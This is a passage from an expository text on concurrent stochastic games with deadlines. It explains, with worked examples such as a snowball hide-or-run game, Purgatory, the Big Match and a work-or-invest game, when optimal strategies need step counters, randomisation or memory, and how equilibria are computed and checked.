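A memoryless runner runs with the same probability $p$ in every round. The plan "run in round $j$" then has probability $(1-p)^{j-1}p$, which is largest for round 1, and the plan "never run" has probability $(1-p)^n$. The thrower's best reply is to guess the likelier of these two, by throwing at once or never throwing. The runner therefore loses with probability $\max\big(p, (1-p)^n\big)$, which is smallest when

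$$p = (1-p)^n.$$

For $n=2$ this gives $p = (3-\sqrt5)/2 \approx 0.382$, so the best memoryless runner wins with probability about 0.618 instead of 0.667. For $n=3$ the winning probability is about 0.682 instead of 0.75.

The thrower needs a counter too. If the thrower throws with the same probability $q$ in every round, the runner picks the plan the thrower is least likely to match. For two or more rounds, the thrower's best choice is $q = 1/n$, and the thrower then hits or delays the runner with probability $\frac1n\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{n-1}$.

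| Rounds | Runner's value | With the best memoryless runner | With the best memoryless thrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.852 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.835 | 0.961 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.996 |

The differences shrink as the deadline gets later, but the relative gaps remain. At 100 rounds, a memoryless runner loses more than three times as often as necessary, and this ratio keeps growing slowly with $n$. A memoryless thrower succeeds about $e \approx 2.7$ times less often than they could.

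A little memory recovers some of the loss. With three rounds, a runner who can only tell the first round from the later ones does best to run with probability about 0.276 in the first round and 0.382 in each later one, and wins with probability about 0.724. A runner who counts every round wins with probability 0.75. If memory updates are deterministic, no smaller machine can do as well as the counter, because the $n$ optimal probabilities all differ and each needs its own memory value.

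### Any bounded until objective

Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the same recursion for every zero-sum bounded until objective. For a state $s$ with $n$ steps left, the value is

$$v_n(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in T,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \notin T \text{ and } s \notin L,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \in L \setminus T \text{ and } n = 0,\\ \mathrm{val}(Z) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{val}(Z)$ is the value of the single-round matrix game that backward induction builds for $s$ from the values with $n-1$ steps left.

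A step-dependent strategy is always enough for such an objective, because as long as play has stayed in $L$ and not yet reached $T$, the player's chance of success depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. The optimal mixtures for each state and step therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same approach works for bounded rewards.

The player has to store one distribution for every combination of step and open state (a state in $L$ but not in $T$). With a deadline of 10 steps, this takes ten times the storage of a memoryless strategy.

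One can also build the counter into the game by making each pair of a state and a number of steps a separate state. A memoryless strategy in this larger game is a step-dependent strategy in the original. Kwiatkowska and colleagues do this when one side has a deadline and the other doesn't. This simplifies the algorithm, but the strategy still has to store as many choices as before.

Players need to count steps because of the deadline, not because they move simultaneously. Suppose a single traveller has two steps to get home. A shortcut gets them home with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a dead end. Waiting for a bus gets them home with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves them where they were. The best strategy is to wait first and then, if necessary, take the shortcut. This strategy is deterministic but depends on the step, and it succeeds with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$.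 The best memoryless strategy takes the shortcut with probability about 0.46 at each step and succeeds with probability only about 0.54. The runner and the thrower need both a counter and randomisation, while the players of rock-paper-scissors need only randomisation.

### Without a deadline

Without a deadline, the thrower wins if the game never ends. The runner's value is then 1, because $v(n) = n/(n+1)$ tends to 1.

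A runner can come as close to this as they want without any memory, by running with a small probability $\varepsilon$ in every round. If the thrower throws in round $j$, the snowball hits only if the runner chose exactly that round, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{j-1}\varepsilon \le \varepsilon$. If the thrower never throws, the runner gets home with probability 1, since sooner or later they will run. The runner therefore wins with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Kiefer and colleagues calculate the result for a thrower who throws with probability $x > 0$ in every round:

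$$1 - \frac{x\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + x(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

This is smallest for $x = 1$, so the thrower's best reply is to throw immediately.

But no strategy wins with probability 1 against every thrower. If the runner never runs, the thrower can wait forever. Otherwise the runner has a positive probability of first running in some particular round, and a thrower who throws in that round hits them with positive probability. With a deadline of $n$ rounds, the runner's best strategy was to choose among $n+1$ plans with equal probability. Without a deadline there are infinitely many plans, and no probability distribution gives them all the same weight.

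The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, whatever memory the players have. Suppose there were one, in which the runner wins with probability $u$. The thrower's probabilities of throwing in round 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to at most 1, so there are rounds in which this probability is as small as we like. The runner could hide until such a round and then run, winning with probability as close to 1 as they want. So $u$ must be 1. But then the thrower would gain by throwing in a round in which the runner may run or, if the runner never runs, by waiting forever.

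This is the example behind Alluwaym and colleagues' remark that concurrent reachability games need not have exact equilibria, but the game does have simple ε-equilibria. If the runner runs with probability $\varepsilon$ in every round, they win with probability between $1-\varepsilon$ and 1 whatever the thrower does, so neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. The situation is the same after every open history, so this is a memoryless subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium.

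Such ε-equilibria exist in every finite zero-sum game of this kind. Hugh Everett proved that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the player trying to reach the target has a memoryless strategy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the value from every state, as Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010) recount in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*. The opponent has a memoryless strategy that achieves the value exactly. With three or more players, even ε-equilibria can require the players to keep track of time, as an example in a later section shows.

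The thrower's value is 0, so every strategy is optimal for them, but they might still want to stop the runner from winning with probability 1. A memoryless thrower cannot do this. If they throw with positive probability in every round, the runner can hide until the snowball is gone, and if they never throw, the runner can run at once. One secret bit of memory is enough. The thrower tosses a coin before the game. On heads they never throw, and on tails they throw with probability 1/2 in every round. A runner who plans to run in round $j$ then loses with probability $2^{-(j+1)}$, and one who never runs loses with probability 1/2. The bit has to stay secret, because a runner who knew that the coin had landed heads would run at once. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* proves that two memory values are enough for this purpose in every finite concurrent game in which a player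 wants to keep play away from a target.

### Why the limit of good strategies is useless

As the deadline gets longer, the runner's optimal strategies do not converge to an optimal strategy for the game without a deadline. With 99 rounds left, the runner runs with probability 1/100. Running with this probability in every round of the game without a deadline guarantees reaching the target with probability 0.99. With 999 rounds left, the runner runs with probability 1/1000, which guarantees 0.999 in the same way. These running probabilities tend to 0, so the limit strategy is never to run, which guarantees nothing.

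Solving the single-round game with the true value leads to the same mistake. If $v(n-1)$ in the table is replaced by 1, hiding gives 1 against either reply, while running with any positive probability gives less than 1 against a throw. Hiding is therefore the only optimal choice for the round, but a runner who always hides is stalling. In finite turn-based games, a player can avoid stalling by choosing another action that preserves the value, but here no other choice preserves it.

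The opponent, who wants to avoid the target, does not face this problem. Kiefer and colleagues prove that in each state the opponent can choose any mixture of actions that keeps the expected value of the next state at least as high as the value of the current state. The opponent's value then never falls on average, and they win if play never ends.

This matters for value iteration because, as Hansen and colleagues note, its result after $t$ rounds is exactly the value of the game with a deadline of $t$ steps. Successive results can be much closer to each other than to the value without a deadline. In the snowball game they differ by $1/(n(n+1))$, so an algorithm that stops once the difference is below 0.0001 stops at $n=100$ and returns about 0.990. Its error is about a hundred times the threshold.

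Keeping the final round's choices works for the runner, but not in general. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) points out that a memoryless strategy taken from one step of value iteration need not guarantee the value computed at that step. Suppose two rooms are joined by a corridor, and each room has a door that leads to the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a dead end. With two steps left, walking to the other room and trying its door is as good as trying the door in the current room at once. If the algorithm breaks both ties in favour of the corridor and the player keeps these choices, they will walk back and forth forever and reach the target with probability 0, although the algorithm computed 1/2.

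One remedy is to also compute an upper bound on the value and stop when the two bounds are close. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, show why the obvious upper bound fails by adding a slippery path to the snowball game. A runner who runs while the thrower waits gets home, falls and gets wet, or stays where they are, with probability 1/3 each. The lower bounds 0, 0.25, 0.36 and so on approach the value, which is now 1/2. The upper bound starts at 1 and never moves, because as long as the bush has an upper bound of 1, hiding seems to be worth 1 whatever the thrower does. Their algorithm finds sets of states where play could stay forever and repeatedly lowers the upper bounds there to what the player can achieve by leaving the set. They present it as the first correct stopping rule of this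 kind for concurrent games, after two earlier proposals turned out to be flawed.

On the slippery path, the runner can win with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the thrower does, by running with probability 1/2 in every round, although Grobelna and colleagues also write that the runner can only approach 1/2 there. If the thrower throws, the runner is equally likely to be running or hiding. If the thrower waits, the runner is equally likely to get home or to fall. The thrower can hold the runner to 1/2 by always waiting, so this version has an exact memoryless equilibrium. As the deadline grows, the optimal probability of running tends to 1/2 and not to 0, so in this version the limit is a good strategy. Whether an optimal strategy exists can therefore depend on the transition probabilities, even when the players have the same choices.

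### If the game has to end

Another way to restore an exact equilibrium is to make the game a stopping game. Suppose that whenever the runner hides and the thrower waits, it gets dark with probability $c$ and the runner loses. Hiding against a wait is then worth $(1-c)v$, where $v$ is the value, and the earlier formula becomes

$$v = \frac{1}{2-(1-c)v}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt c}.$$

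Both players act with probability $1-v = \sqrt c/(1+\sqrt c)$ in every round. For $c = 0.01$, the value is about 0.909 and this probability is 1/11, the same as with a deadline of ten rounds. For $c = 0.05$, the value is about 0.817 and the probability is about 0.183.

Neither player needs a counter, because the expected time remaining is the same in every round. Both strategies are exactly optimal after every open history, so they form a memoryless subgame-perfect equilibrium. Putting off running now carries a penalty, so the trap of the previous section disappears. Kiefer and colleagues use a related device, "leaky games", to turn the problem of reaching a target into one of avoiding a state.

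As $c$ tends to 0, the value tends to 1 and the probability of running tends to 0, so the equilibrium disappears in the limit. Because $\sqrt{0.05}$ is irrational, this game is also an example of how simple rational probabilities can lead to an irrational value. Algorithms for such games generally have to approximate.

### How small the probabilities must become

Without a deadline, a memoryless strategy needs only one distribution per state, but some of its probabilities can be extremely small. Everett measures this by the patience of a strategy, which is $1/p$, where $p$ is the smallest non-zero probability the strategy uses. To guarantee reaching the target with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in the snowball game, a memoryless runner must run with a positive probability of at most $\varepsilon$, so the patience is at least $1/\varepsilon$.

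Larger games can require far more. In a game called Purgatory, a guard hides a number between 1 and $m$, and an escapee tries to guess it. The escapee wins by guessing correctly $N$ times in a row. A guess that is too high loses immediately, and one that is too low sends the escapee back to the beginning. With $N=1$ and $m=2$, this is the snowball game, where guessing 2 means running and hiding 1 means throwing.

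Take $m=2$ and let $p_i$ be the probability that the escapee guesses 2 in round $i$ of an attempt. Suppose the guard hides 1 in round $i$ and 2 in every later round. The escapee loses in round $i$ with probability $p_i$, and otherwise has to guess 2 in every remaining round to win. To keep the overall probability of losing near $\varepsilon$, the escapee therefore needs roughly

$$p_i \;\le\; \varepsilon \cdot p_{i+1}\, p_{i+2} \cdots p_N .$$

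The last probability can be about $\varepsilon$, the one before it $\varepsilon^2$, then $\varepsilon^4$ and $\varepsilon^8$, and so on back to the first, which is about $\varepsilon^{2^{N-1}}$. For seven rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is $10^{-64}$. This agrees with Hansen and colleagues, who report that a strategy that guarantees more than 0.9 in this seven-round game needs about 64 decimal digits. They also ran strategy iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly improves a memoryless strategy, on the same game. After a hundred million iterations, the strategy it had found guaranteed the escapee only 0.248, although the value is 1.

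Their general result is that for $m \ge 2$ and all sufficiently large $N$, a memoryless strategy that guarantees even $4m^{-N/2}$ in Purgatory must have patience at least

$$2^{m^{N/3}}.$$

This bound is doubly exponential, meaning that its exponent grows exponentially. For $m = 2$, adding three rounds squares the bound. Writing such a probability in binary takes exponentially many digits. An upper bound of the same type, $(1/\varepsilon)^{m^{O(N)}}$, holds for every concurrent reachability game with $N$ open states and at most $m$ actions per player in each.

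The proof uses the connection with deadlines. If a strategy has patience $l$, then from any state where the opponent can't shut the player out for certain, it reaches the target within $N$ steps with probability at least $l^{-N}$. A strategy with low patience therefore succeeds fairly quickly if it succeeds at all, so a deadline would reduce the player's chance of success only a little. But in Purgatory a deadline reduces that chance a lot unless it is enormous, so a good strategy must have enormous patience. Even with one round, progress is slow when there are more numbers to choose from. With five numbers, the escapee needs more than seven million attempts before the value with a deadline comes within 0.01 of 1, compared with 99 rounds in the snowball game.

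The guard in Purgatory doesn't need small probabilities, because the value is 1 and any guard strategy is optimal. In *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*, Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015) show that the player who avoids the target can need them in other games. In their version, a fair coin decides before each attempt which player has to escape, and the avoiding player wins if nobody ever succeeds. Both players then need doubly exponential patience to play optimally or nearly optimally. The avoiding player has an optimal memoryless strategy in every game, but storing it may be impractical.

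Chatterjee and colleagues extend the bound to equilibria between players whose goals are not opposed. In some games where at least one player wants to reach a target, every player needs doubly exponential patience for a memoryless ε-equilibrium. If all the players only want to stay in a safe set of states, exponential patience is enough. A memoryless strategy can therefore take a lot of space to write down, even though it doesn't use the past.

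### Where small probabilities stop working: the Big Match

In hide-or-run, a fixed small probability can replace the counter when there is no deadline, but this no longer works when a player wants a high average reward over an unlimited time. The standard example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. In every round, player 2 chooses 0 or 1 and player 1 tries to predict the choice, earning 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if not. Once player 1 predicts 1, player 1 receives that round's reward in every later round.

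With a deadline, player 1 is as likely to take the irreversible step of predicting 1 as the runner is to run. To find this probability $p$ when $n$ rounds are left, suppose the $n-1$ rounds after this one are worth $(n-1)/2$ in total. If player 2 chooses 0, player 1 expects $(1-p)\frac{n+1}{2}$, and if player 2 chooses 1, player 1 expects $pn + (1-p)\frac{n-1}{2}$. These are equal when $p = 1/(n+1)$, and the game is then worth $n/2$, or 1/2 per round.

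Without a deadline, any fixed probability of predicting 1 fails. If it is positive, player 2 always chooses 0, and the game eventually freezes at 0. If it is zero, player 2 always chooses 1. A step counter doesn't help either. If the probabilities of predicting 1 in successive rounds have an infinite sum, choosing 0 forever again freezes the game at 0. If the sum is finite, player 2 can choose 0 until the sum of the remaining probabilities is close to zero, and choose 1 from then on. The game is then very unlikely to freeze at 1, and unless it does, player 1 earns nothing after the switch.

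Player 1 has to react to what player 2 has done. In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found strategies of this kind that come arbitrarily close to 1/2. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) partly settles how much player 1 must remember. If player 1's public memory, which player 2 can see, takes only finitely many values, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ player 2 can hold the average reward below $\varepsilon$ in all sufficiently long games, even if player 1 also has a clock.

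The proof extends the argument against the step counter. Player 2 starts from the plan of always choosing 0. If player 1 still earns a noticeable amount late in the game, then in those rounds some memory value is fairly likely to occur, yet player 1 hardly ever predicts 1 with it. Player 2 can switch to 1 in those rounds when they see that value, at almost no risk. Repeating this produces a series of plans. Whenever a plan still gives player 1 a noticeable reward in a late round, the next plan switches to 1 at another memory value in that round. There are only finitely many memory values, so only a limited number of plans can give player 1 a noticeable reward in any one late round. Player 2 picks at random from a much longer list of these plans, which keeps player 1's average reward close to 0.

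For every finite zero-sum stochastic game, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman construct near-optimal strategies that, with high probability, use only on the order of $\log n$ public memory values in the first $n$ rounds. The player acts in each round as if future rewards were discounted, and adjusts the discount rate according to how well they have done so far. Earlier strategies recorded every result and needed a number of memory values proportional to $n$. The new strategies need fewer because the player updates the record only with a small probability in each round.

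As with the thrower, it matters whether the memory is secret. If player 2 cannot see player 1's memory, a clock and finitely many memory values are enough for player 1 to play near-optimally in the Big Match. Whether finite private memory is enough in every stochastic game with long-run average rewards is still open.

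## Work or invest: rewards added up over a fixed number of steps

In the games so far, each play ended in success or failure. Under the objective $\mathrm{C}^{\le k}$, players instead collect a reward at every step and want the largest total after $k$ steps. The best choice can again depend on the number of steps left. With several players, whether they need to count steps can also depend on whether the equilibrium must be subgame-perfect.

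### One player

The game has two states, open and funded. At each step in the open state, a player works or invests. Working gives a reward of 1. Investing gives 0 in that step and moves the game to the funded state, where the player receives 3 per step and has no choices to make.

Let $v(n)$ be the player's value in the open state with $n$ steps left. With one step left, working earns 1 and investing earns 0, because the game ends before the investment pays out. So $v(1) = 1$. With two steps left, working now and again in the last step earns 2, while investing earns $0 + 3 = 3$. In general,

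$$v(n) = \max\big(1 + v(n-1),\; 3(n-1)\big),$$

which equals $3(n-1)$ for every $n \ge 2$, since putting off the investment by a step gains 1 and loses 3. The player should therefore invest if at least two steps are left and work if only one is. The threshold depends on the numbers. If the investment paid only 1.2 per step, investing would be strictly better than working only with at least seven steps left.

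Farina remarks that memoryless strategies are typically not optimal in games with a deadline, because the best choice usually depends on the time left. In this game, however, a player who starts with two or more steps doesn't need to count them. "Always invest" earns the maximum, because the first investment succeeds and the player never has to choose again. The strategy is suboptimal only if the player is still in the open state at the last step.

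Chance can leave the player in the open state with one step left. Suppose that an investment succeeds with probability 0.8, and that otherwise the player earns nothing in that step and stays in the open state. With two steps, the best plan is to invest and, if that fails, to work. This earns $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1 = 2.6$ on average. A memoryless player who invests with probability $q$ at each step earns $2 - 0.4q + 0.8q^2$ on average, which is at most 2.4, reached at $q = 1$. The player therefore needs the counter to do as well as possible from the start.

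### Two players

Now suppose the investment succeeds exactly when two players invest in the same step. Each then gets 0 in that step and 3 in every later one. Otherwise, a player who works gets 1, a player who invests alone gets 0, and the state stays open.

Suppose that the open state is worth $v$ to each player with $n-1$ steps left. With $n$ steps left, backward induction builds this single-round game:

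| | Player 2 works | Player 2 invests |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 works | $1+v,\ 1+v$ | $1+v,\ v$ |
| Player 1 invests | $v,\ 1+v$ | $3(n-1),\ 3(n-1)$ |

A worker earns $1+v$ whatever the other player does, so investing is worthwhile only for a player who expects the other to invest too.

With one step left, $v = 0$. A player who invests earns 0 and a player who works earns 1, whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is that both work.

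With two steps left, $v = 1$. If both players work, each gets 2, and a player who switches to investing gets only 1. If both invest, each gets 3, and a player who switches to working gets 2. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player invests with probability 1/2, but each expects only 2, the same as when both work.

With three steps left, the value of working together depends on which equilibrium the players would choose with two steps left. If they would invest, $v = 3$ and working together is worth 4 to each player. If they would work, $v = 2$ and it is worth 3. Investing together is worth 6 to each player in both cases, because the players then never return to the open state. Working together and investing together are both equilibria in either case.

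The same holds for any larger number of steps. Each step except the last has three equilibria, two deterministic and one randomised, so a $k$-step game has $3^{k-1}$ subgame-perfect equilibria in step-dependent strategies. For $k = 3$ there are nine, in which each player gets 3, 4 or 6. Under the welfare rule, the players invest together whenever at least two steps are left.

### "Always invest" fails at the last step

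Suppose $k = 3$ and both players use the memoryless strategy "always invest". Each earns 6. A player who works in the first step gets 1 and can then earn at most 3 more, so nobody gains by deviating. The players have no choices in the funded state. "Always invest" is therefore a Nash equilibrium from every state, and it is subgame-perfect by Kwiatkowska and colleagues' definition.

But if both players work in the first two steps, one step is left. Under these strategies both players still invest in that step, for a reward of 0, though either could get 1 by working. The profile is not a Nash equilibrium in this subgame, so it is not subgame-perfect.

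The only memoryless subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to always work. A player who invests with any positive probability in the last step loses reward, so both must work there for certain, and a memoryless player cannot tell the last step from the others. Always working is subgame-perfect because a player never gains by investing alone, but it earns each player only 3 instead of 6. With a deadline of ten steps, it earns each player 10 instead of 27.

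This loss occurs only when the deadline and subgame perfection are combined. Without subgame perfection, "always invest" is good enough. To remove the deadline, suppose instead that the game ends with probability 0.1 after each step, so the players always have ten steps left on average. A funded player expects $3 \times 10 = 30$, so investing together gives each player an expected $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, while working once and investing afterwards gives $1 + 0.9 \times 27 = 25.3$. The memoryless strategy "always invest" is then subgame-perfect.

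Another option is to accept an approximate equilibrium. With the deadline, no player can gain more than 1 by abandoning "always invest", whatever the history, so the profile is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for $\varepsilon = 1$. Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. With a deadline of 100 steps, a player could gain at most 1 on a total of 297.

The players can earn 6 each without a full step counter. Both invest in the first step and work in every later one. If somebody fails to invest at the start, both still work until the end, which is an equilibrium of the remaining game. A player only has to remember whether the first step is over, so two memory values are enough for any deadline. The snowball game needs much more memory because its optimal probability is different at every step. However, this strategy can earn less than possible after a mistake. If both players work in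 the first step and two steps remain, they earn 2 each by working, but could earn 3 each by investing first. If investments can fail by chance, the players can end up in this situation even when both follow the strategy. With a success probability of 0.8 and three steps, the strategy earns 5.2 on average, while one that keeps investing until the last step earns 5.32.

A strategy that is an equilibrium from every state can thus fail to be subgame-perfect, and the reverse also happens. Suppose a lobby precedes the open state in the one-player game. The player spends one step in the lobby without reward, and the deadline is two steps. A player who starts in the lobby reaches the open state with one step left, so "always work" is subgame-perfect from the lobby. A player who starts in the open state has two steps and should invest, so "always work" is not an equilibrium from that state.

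### Backward induction for rewards

Kwiatkowska and colleagues solve both kinds of bounded reward with the usual backward induction. The two objectives differ only in the starting values and in the immediate reward that each step adds to player $i$'s payoff:

| Objective | Value $v_i^0(s)$ with no steps left | Reward $r_i(s,a)$ added at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over $k$ steps, $\mathrm{C}^{\le k}$ | 0 | $r_{A,i}(s,a) + r_{S,i}(s)$ |
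| Reward at step $k$, $\mathrm{I}^{=k}$ | $r_{S,i}(s)$ | 0 |

One player may even have one of these objectives and another player the other, as long as each payoff uses the right row.

The choices that the recursion records depend only on the state and the number of steps left. This is enough for subgame perfection even though the players may use any history. Rewards already collected are the same whatever a player does next, so they cannot affect what the player prefers. A player also cannot gain by deviating at several steps. After the last step at which a deviating plan differs from the recorded strategy, the player follows that strategy again, so the deviation at that step only changes one action in a single-round game in which the player was already playing a best reply. Undoing it leaves the player no worse off. Repeating this for the last remaining deviation restores the recorded strategy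 after at most $k$ rounds, so the original plan gained nothing. This argument is called the one-shot deviation principle, and here the deadline guarantees that there is a last step to start from.

John Nash proved that every single-round game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise, so every step of the recursion has a solution. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that every concurrent stochastic game with finitely many states and actions and a bounded number of steps has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in randomised strategies that depend only on the state and the time remaining. Randomisation is necessary in the snowball game with a deadline but not in the work-or-invest game.

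The theorem shows that such an equilibrium exists, but it may not be the best one. When a step has several equilibria, players can sometimes do better by choosing among them based on an earlier move, as a later section shows.

### Reward at one particular step

The counter can matter even more when the reward depends only on the state at step $k$. Suppose that a photographer takes a single picture at step $k$, and that one player has a rocket that bursts one step after launch and then leaves only smoke. A picture of the burst is worth 5 and any other picture is worth 0. If the player launches with more than one step left, the picture shows only smoke. The best strategy is to wait until exactly one step is left and then launch, which earns 5.

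A deterministic memoryless player launches at once or never, and earns 0 if $k \ge 2$. A randomised memoryless player does best by launching with probability $1/k$ at every step, which for $k = 3$ earns $5 \times \frac13 \times \left(\frac23\right)^2 \approx 0.74$. To earn the full reward, the player must count steps, whether or not subgame perfection is required, and this needs at least $k$ memory values. A machine with fewer values must return to an earlier one if it waits for $k-1$ steps, so it can also launch at the wrong time.

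Kwiatkowska and colleagues use reward at step $k$ to model a public good game over several months. Three players start with 10 euros each, and each month, each player puts 0, 5 or 10 euros into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor $f$ and shared equally. The factor starts at 2, and each month it rises by 0.2 with probability 0.1, falls by 0.2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays the same. The state records the month, the factor and each player's capital, and one of their example queries is for the expected total capital after four months.

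This model includes both the capital and the month in its state, which is useful in general. The capital is the running total of the profits, so including it turns a summed reward into a reward at one step, but requires a separate state for every possible total. Including the month lets even a memoryless strategy depend on the time.

The players' best strategy is never to invest. A player gets back only $f/3$ of each euro they put in, so investing loses money as long as $f$ is below 3. In the fourth and last month $f$ is at most 2.6, so nobody invests then, whatever has happened before. Nothing a player does in the third month can therefore change what the others do later, so nobody invests in the third month either, and so on back to the start. Everyone ends with 10 euros, although they would each have made a profit of 10 euros in the first month alone if all three had invested everything.

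*Value-Set Iteration* (2025) describes the same unravelling in a repeated game where defecting always beats cooperating in a single step. With any deadline, the players defect at every step, whereas the game without a deadline can sustain cooperation. This difference does not shrink as the deadline gets later, so solving a game with a very late deadline does not always give a good approximation to a game that goes on forever.

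The last step of the work-or-invest game also has a single, poor equilibrium, but that equilibrium does not spread to the earlier steps, because an investment changes the state and keeps yielding rewards afterwards. In the public good game, an investment yields its reward immediately and does not change the next month's incentives.

### Players with different deadlines

The players may stop collecting rewards at different times. Suppose player 1 has a deadline of one step in the work-or-invest game and player 2 has a deadline of three.

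Kwiatkowska and colleagues start the recursion at the shorter deadline. After that, player 1's total can no longer change, so player 1 is indifferent between all actions. The rest of the game is then a Markov decision process in which both players choose whatever is best for player 2. With two steps left for player 2, the best choice in the open state is to invest together, which is worth 3 to player 2. The open state therefore starts with the values (0, 3) instead of (0, 0).

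In the first step, player 1 earns 1 by working and 0 by investing, so player 1 works. Investing would then gain player 2 nothing, so player 2 works too. The values are (1, 4). Player 2 earns less than the 6 that each player can earn when both have a deadline of three steps, because player 1 has no reason to invest before player 1's own deadline has passed.

This result depends on player 1 choosing to help player 2. After the first step, player 1 could just as well keep working until the end, in which case player 2 would also work and earn only 3 in total. Both continuations are equilibria, and the welfare rule selects the helpful one. A designer who controls both players' programs can enforce this choice. If someone else controls player 1, the value of 4 is only the best case.

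The strategies here need only a step counter, because the counter already shows when player 1's deadline has passed. A counter alone may not be enough for a player who wants to reach a target, because that player can be finished at an unpredictable moment.

### One player with a deadline and one without

If one player has a deadline and the other does not, backward induction has no last step to start from. In this case, Kwiatkowska and colleagues build the step counter into the game by making copies $(s, 0), (s, 1), (s, 2), \ldots$ of each state $s$. Each step moves play to the next layer of copies, with the same probabilities as before, until play reaches the top layer and stays there. The player with the deadline collects rewards only below the top layer, so neither objective needs a deadline in the larger game and value iteration applies. The value of the original game in state $s$ is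 the value of the larger game in $(s, 0)$.

A summed reward with a deadline of $k$ steps needs $k+1$ layers, one for each step at which the player still collects and one for the time afterwards. Bounded until and reward at step $k$ need $k+2$ layers. For a bounded until objective, play may still reach the target in layer $k$, so the objective needs one more layer to represent being too late. Reward at step $k$ needs the extra layer because a reward that accumulates until a target leaves out the target state itself, so the player has to collect the reward in layer $k$ before the objective ends.

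Take the work-or-invest game that ends with probability 0.1 after each step. Player 1 adds up rewards over three steps, while player 2 collects until the game ends. The game has three states (open, funded and ended), so the larger game has 12. Working down from the top layer, the values in the open state are:

| Steps taken | Steps left for player 1 | What the players do | Player 1's value | Player 2's value |
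|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0 | both invest | 0 | 27 |
| 2 | 1 | both work | 1 | 25.3 |
| 1 | 2 | both invest | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0 | 3 | both invest | 5.13 | 27 |

Player 2 has no deadline, but should invest at every step except when player 1 has exactly one step left, because player 1 is certain to work then. One player's deadline can therefore force every player to count steps. The counter can stop at 3, so four memory values are enough, even though the game has no fixed length.

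The number of states in the construction grows in proportion to the deadline, so with $k = 1000$ this three-state game becomes one with 3,003 states. The result is also only approximate, as always with value iteration.

### Checking whether a profile is an equilibrium

In games where each player wants to reach a target within a common deadline, checking that a given profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium is probably easier than checking that it is a Nash equilibrium, even though subgame perfection demands more. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, prove that checking subgame perfection is in PSPACE, which means that an algorithm can do it using memory polynomial in the length of the input. They also prove that checking a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it takes at most exponential time and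 is as hard as any problem with that property. Every problem in PSPACE can be solved in exponential time, but most computer scientists expect that the converse is false.

Both results assume that the input gives the deadline in binary. A deadline of a million steps takes only 20 binary digits, so an algorithm that goes through the steps one by one takes time exponential in the length of its input. The profile also has to be much shorter than a table with an entry for every step, which is possible if finite machines run the strategies.

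The difference comes from the one-shot deviation principle. If a profile is not subgame-perfect, there is some history after which a player gains by changing a single action and then returning to their strategy. A checker can therefore go through the possible situations, players and actions one at a time, reusing its memory for each. All the strategies are fixed in each case, so the checker only has to compare two probabilities in a process that runs by chance alone, and never has to search for a player's best strategy.

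A strategy can fail to be a Nash equilibrium even if no single change to it is profitable from the start. Suppose a funded player in the one-player game must collect the 3 at each step or get nothing. Over three steps, the strategy "always work, and never collect" earns 3. Investing without collecting earns at most 2, and collecting without investing changes nothing, but doing both can earn 6. A checker for subgame perfection finds the fault in the funded state, where collecting once raises the reward from 0 to 3. A checker for the Nash condition cannot stop there, because the strategy never reaches that state, and a fault in an unreached state may be harmless. "Always invest" in the two-player game has a harmless fault of this kind at the last step, because getting there loses a player more reward than working in that step gains.

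To check the Nash condition, an algorithm therefore has to find out how much a player could earn with the best combination of changes. This is a Markov decision process, since the other players' strategies are fixed. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, prove that computing an optimal strategy for such a process is EXPTIME-complete when the deadline is in binary, which settled a question from a 1987 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis. With two players and a deadline of a few hundred steps, a program can carry out either check by plain backward induction. The difference between the checks appears when the deadline is too long to run through every step.

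## Two senders and one channel: players with different targets

A step counter can't show when a player has reached their target. That player may still have choices afterwards that affect the others, and an equilibrium must specify those choices.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a wireless channel shared by two users as an example of a game whose players have different targets. Each user has one message and enough energy to send it once. At each step, each user sends or waits without knowing what the other will do. A message sent alone always gets through. If both users send at once, their signals interfere, and each message gets through with probability $q$, where $0 < q < 1$.

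### Taking turns or sending at once

The equilibrium depends on what the users want. The table shows the probabilities of success for user 1 and user 2 after one round, if any user with energy left then sends.

| In this round | Each wants to get through eventually | Each wants to be among the first to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Both send | $q,\ q$ | $q,\ q$ |
| Only user 1 sends | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
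| Only user 2 sends | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Both wait | they play on | they play on |

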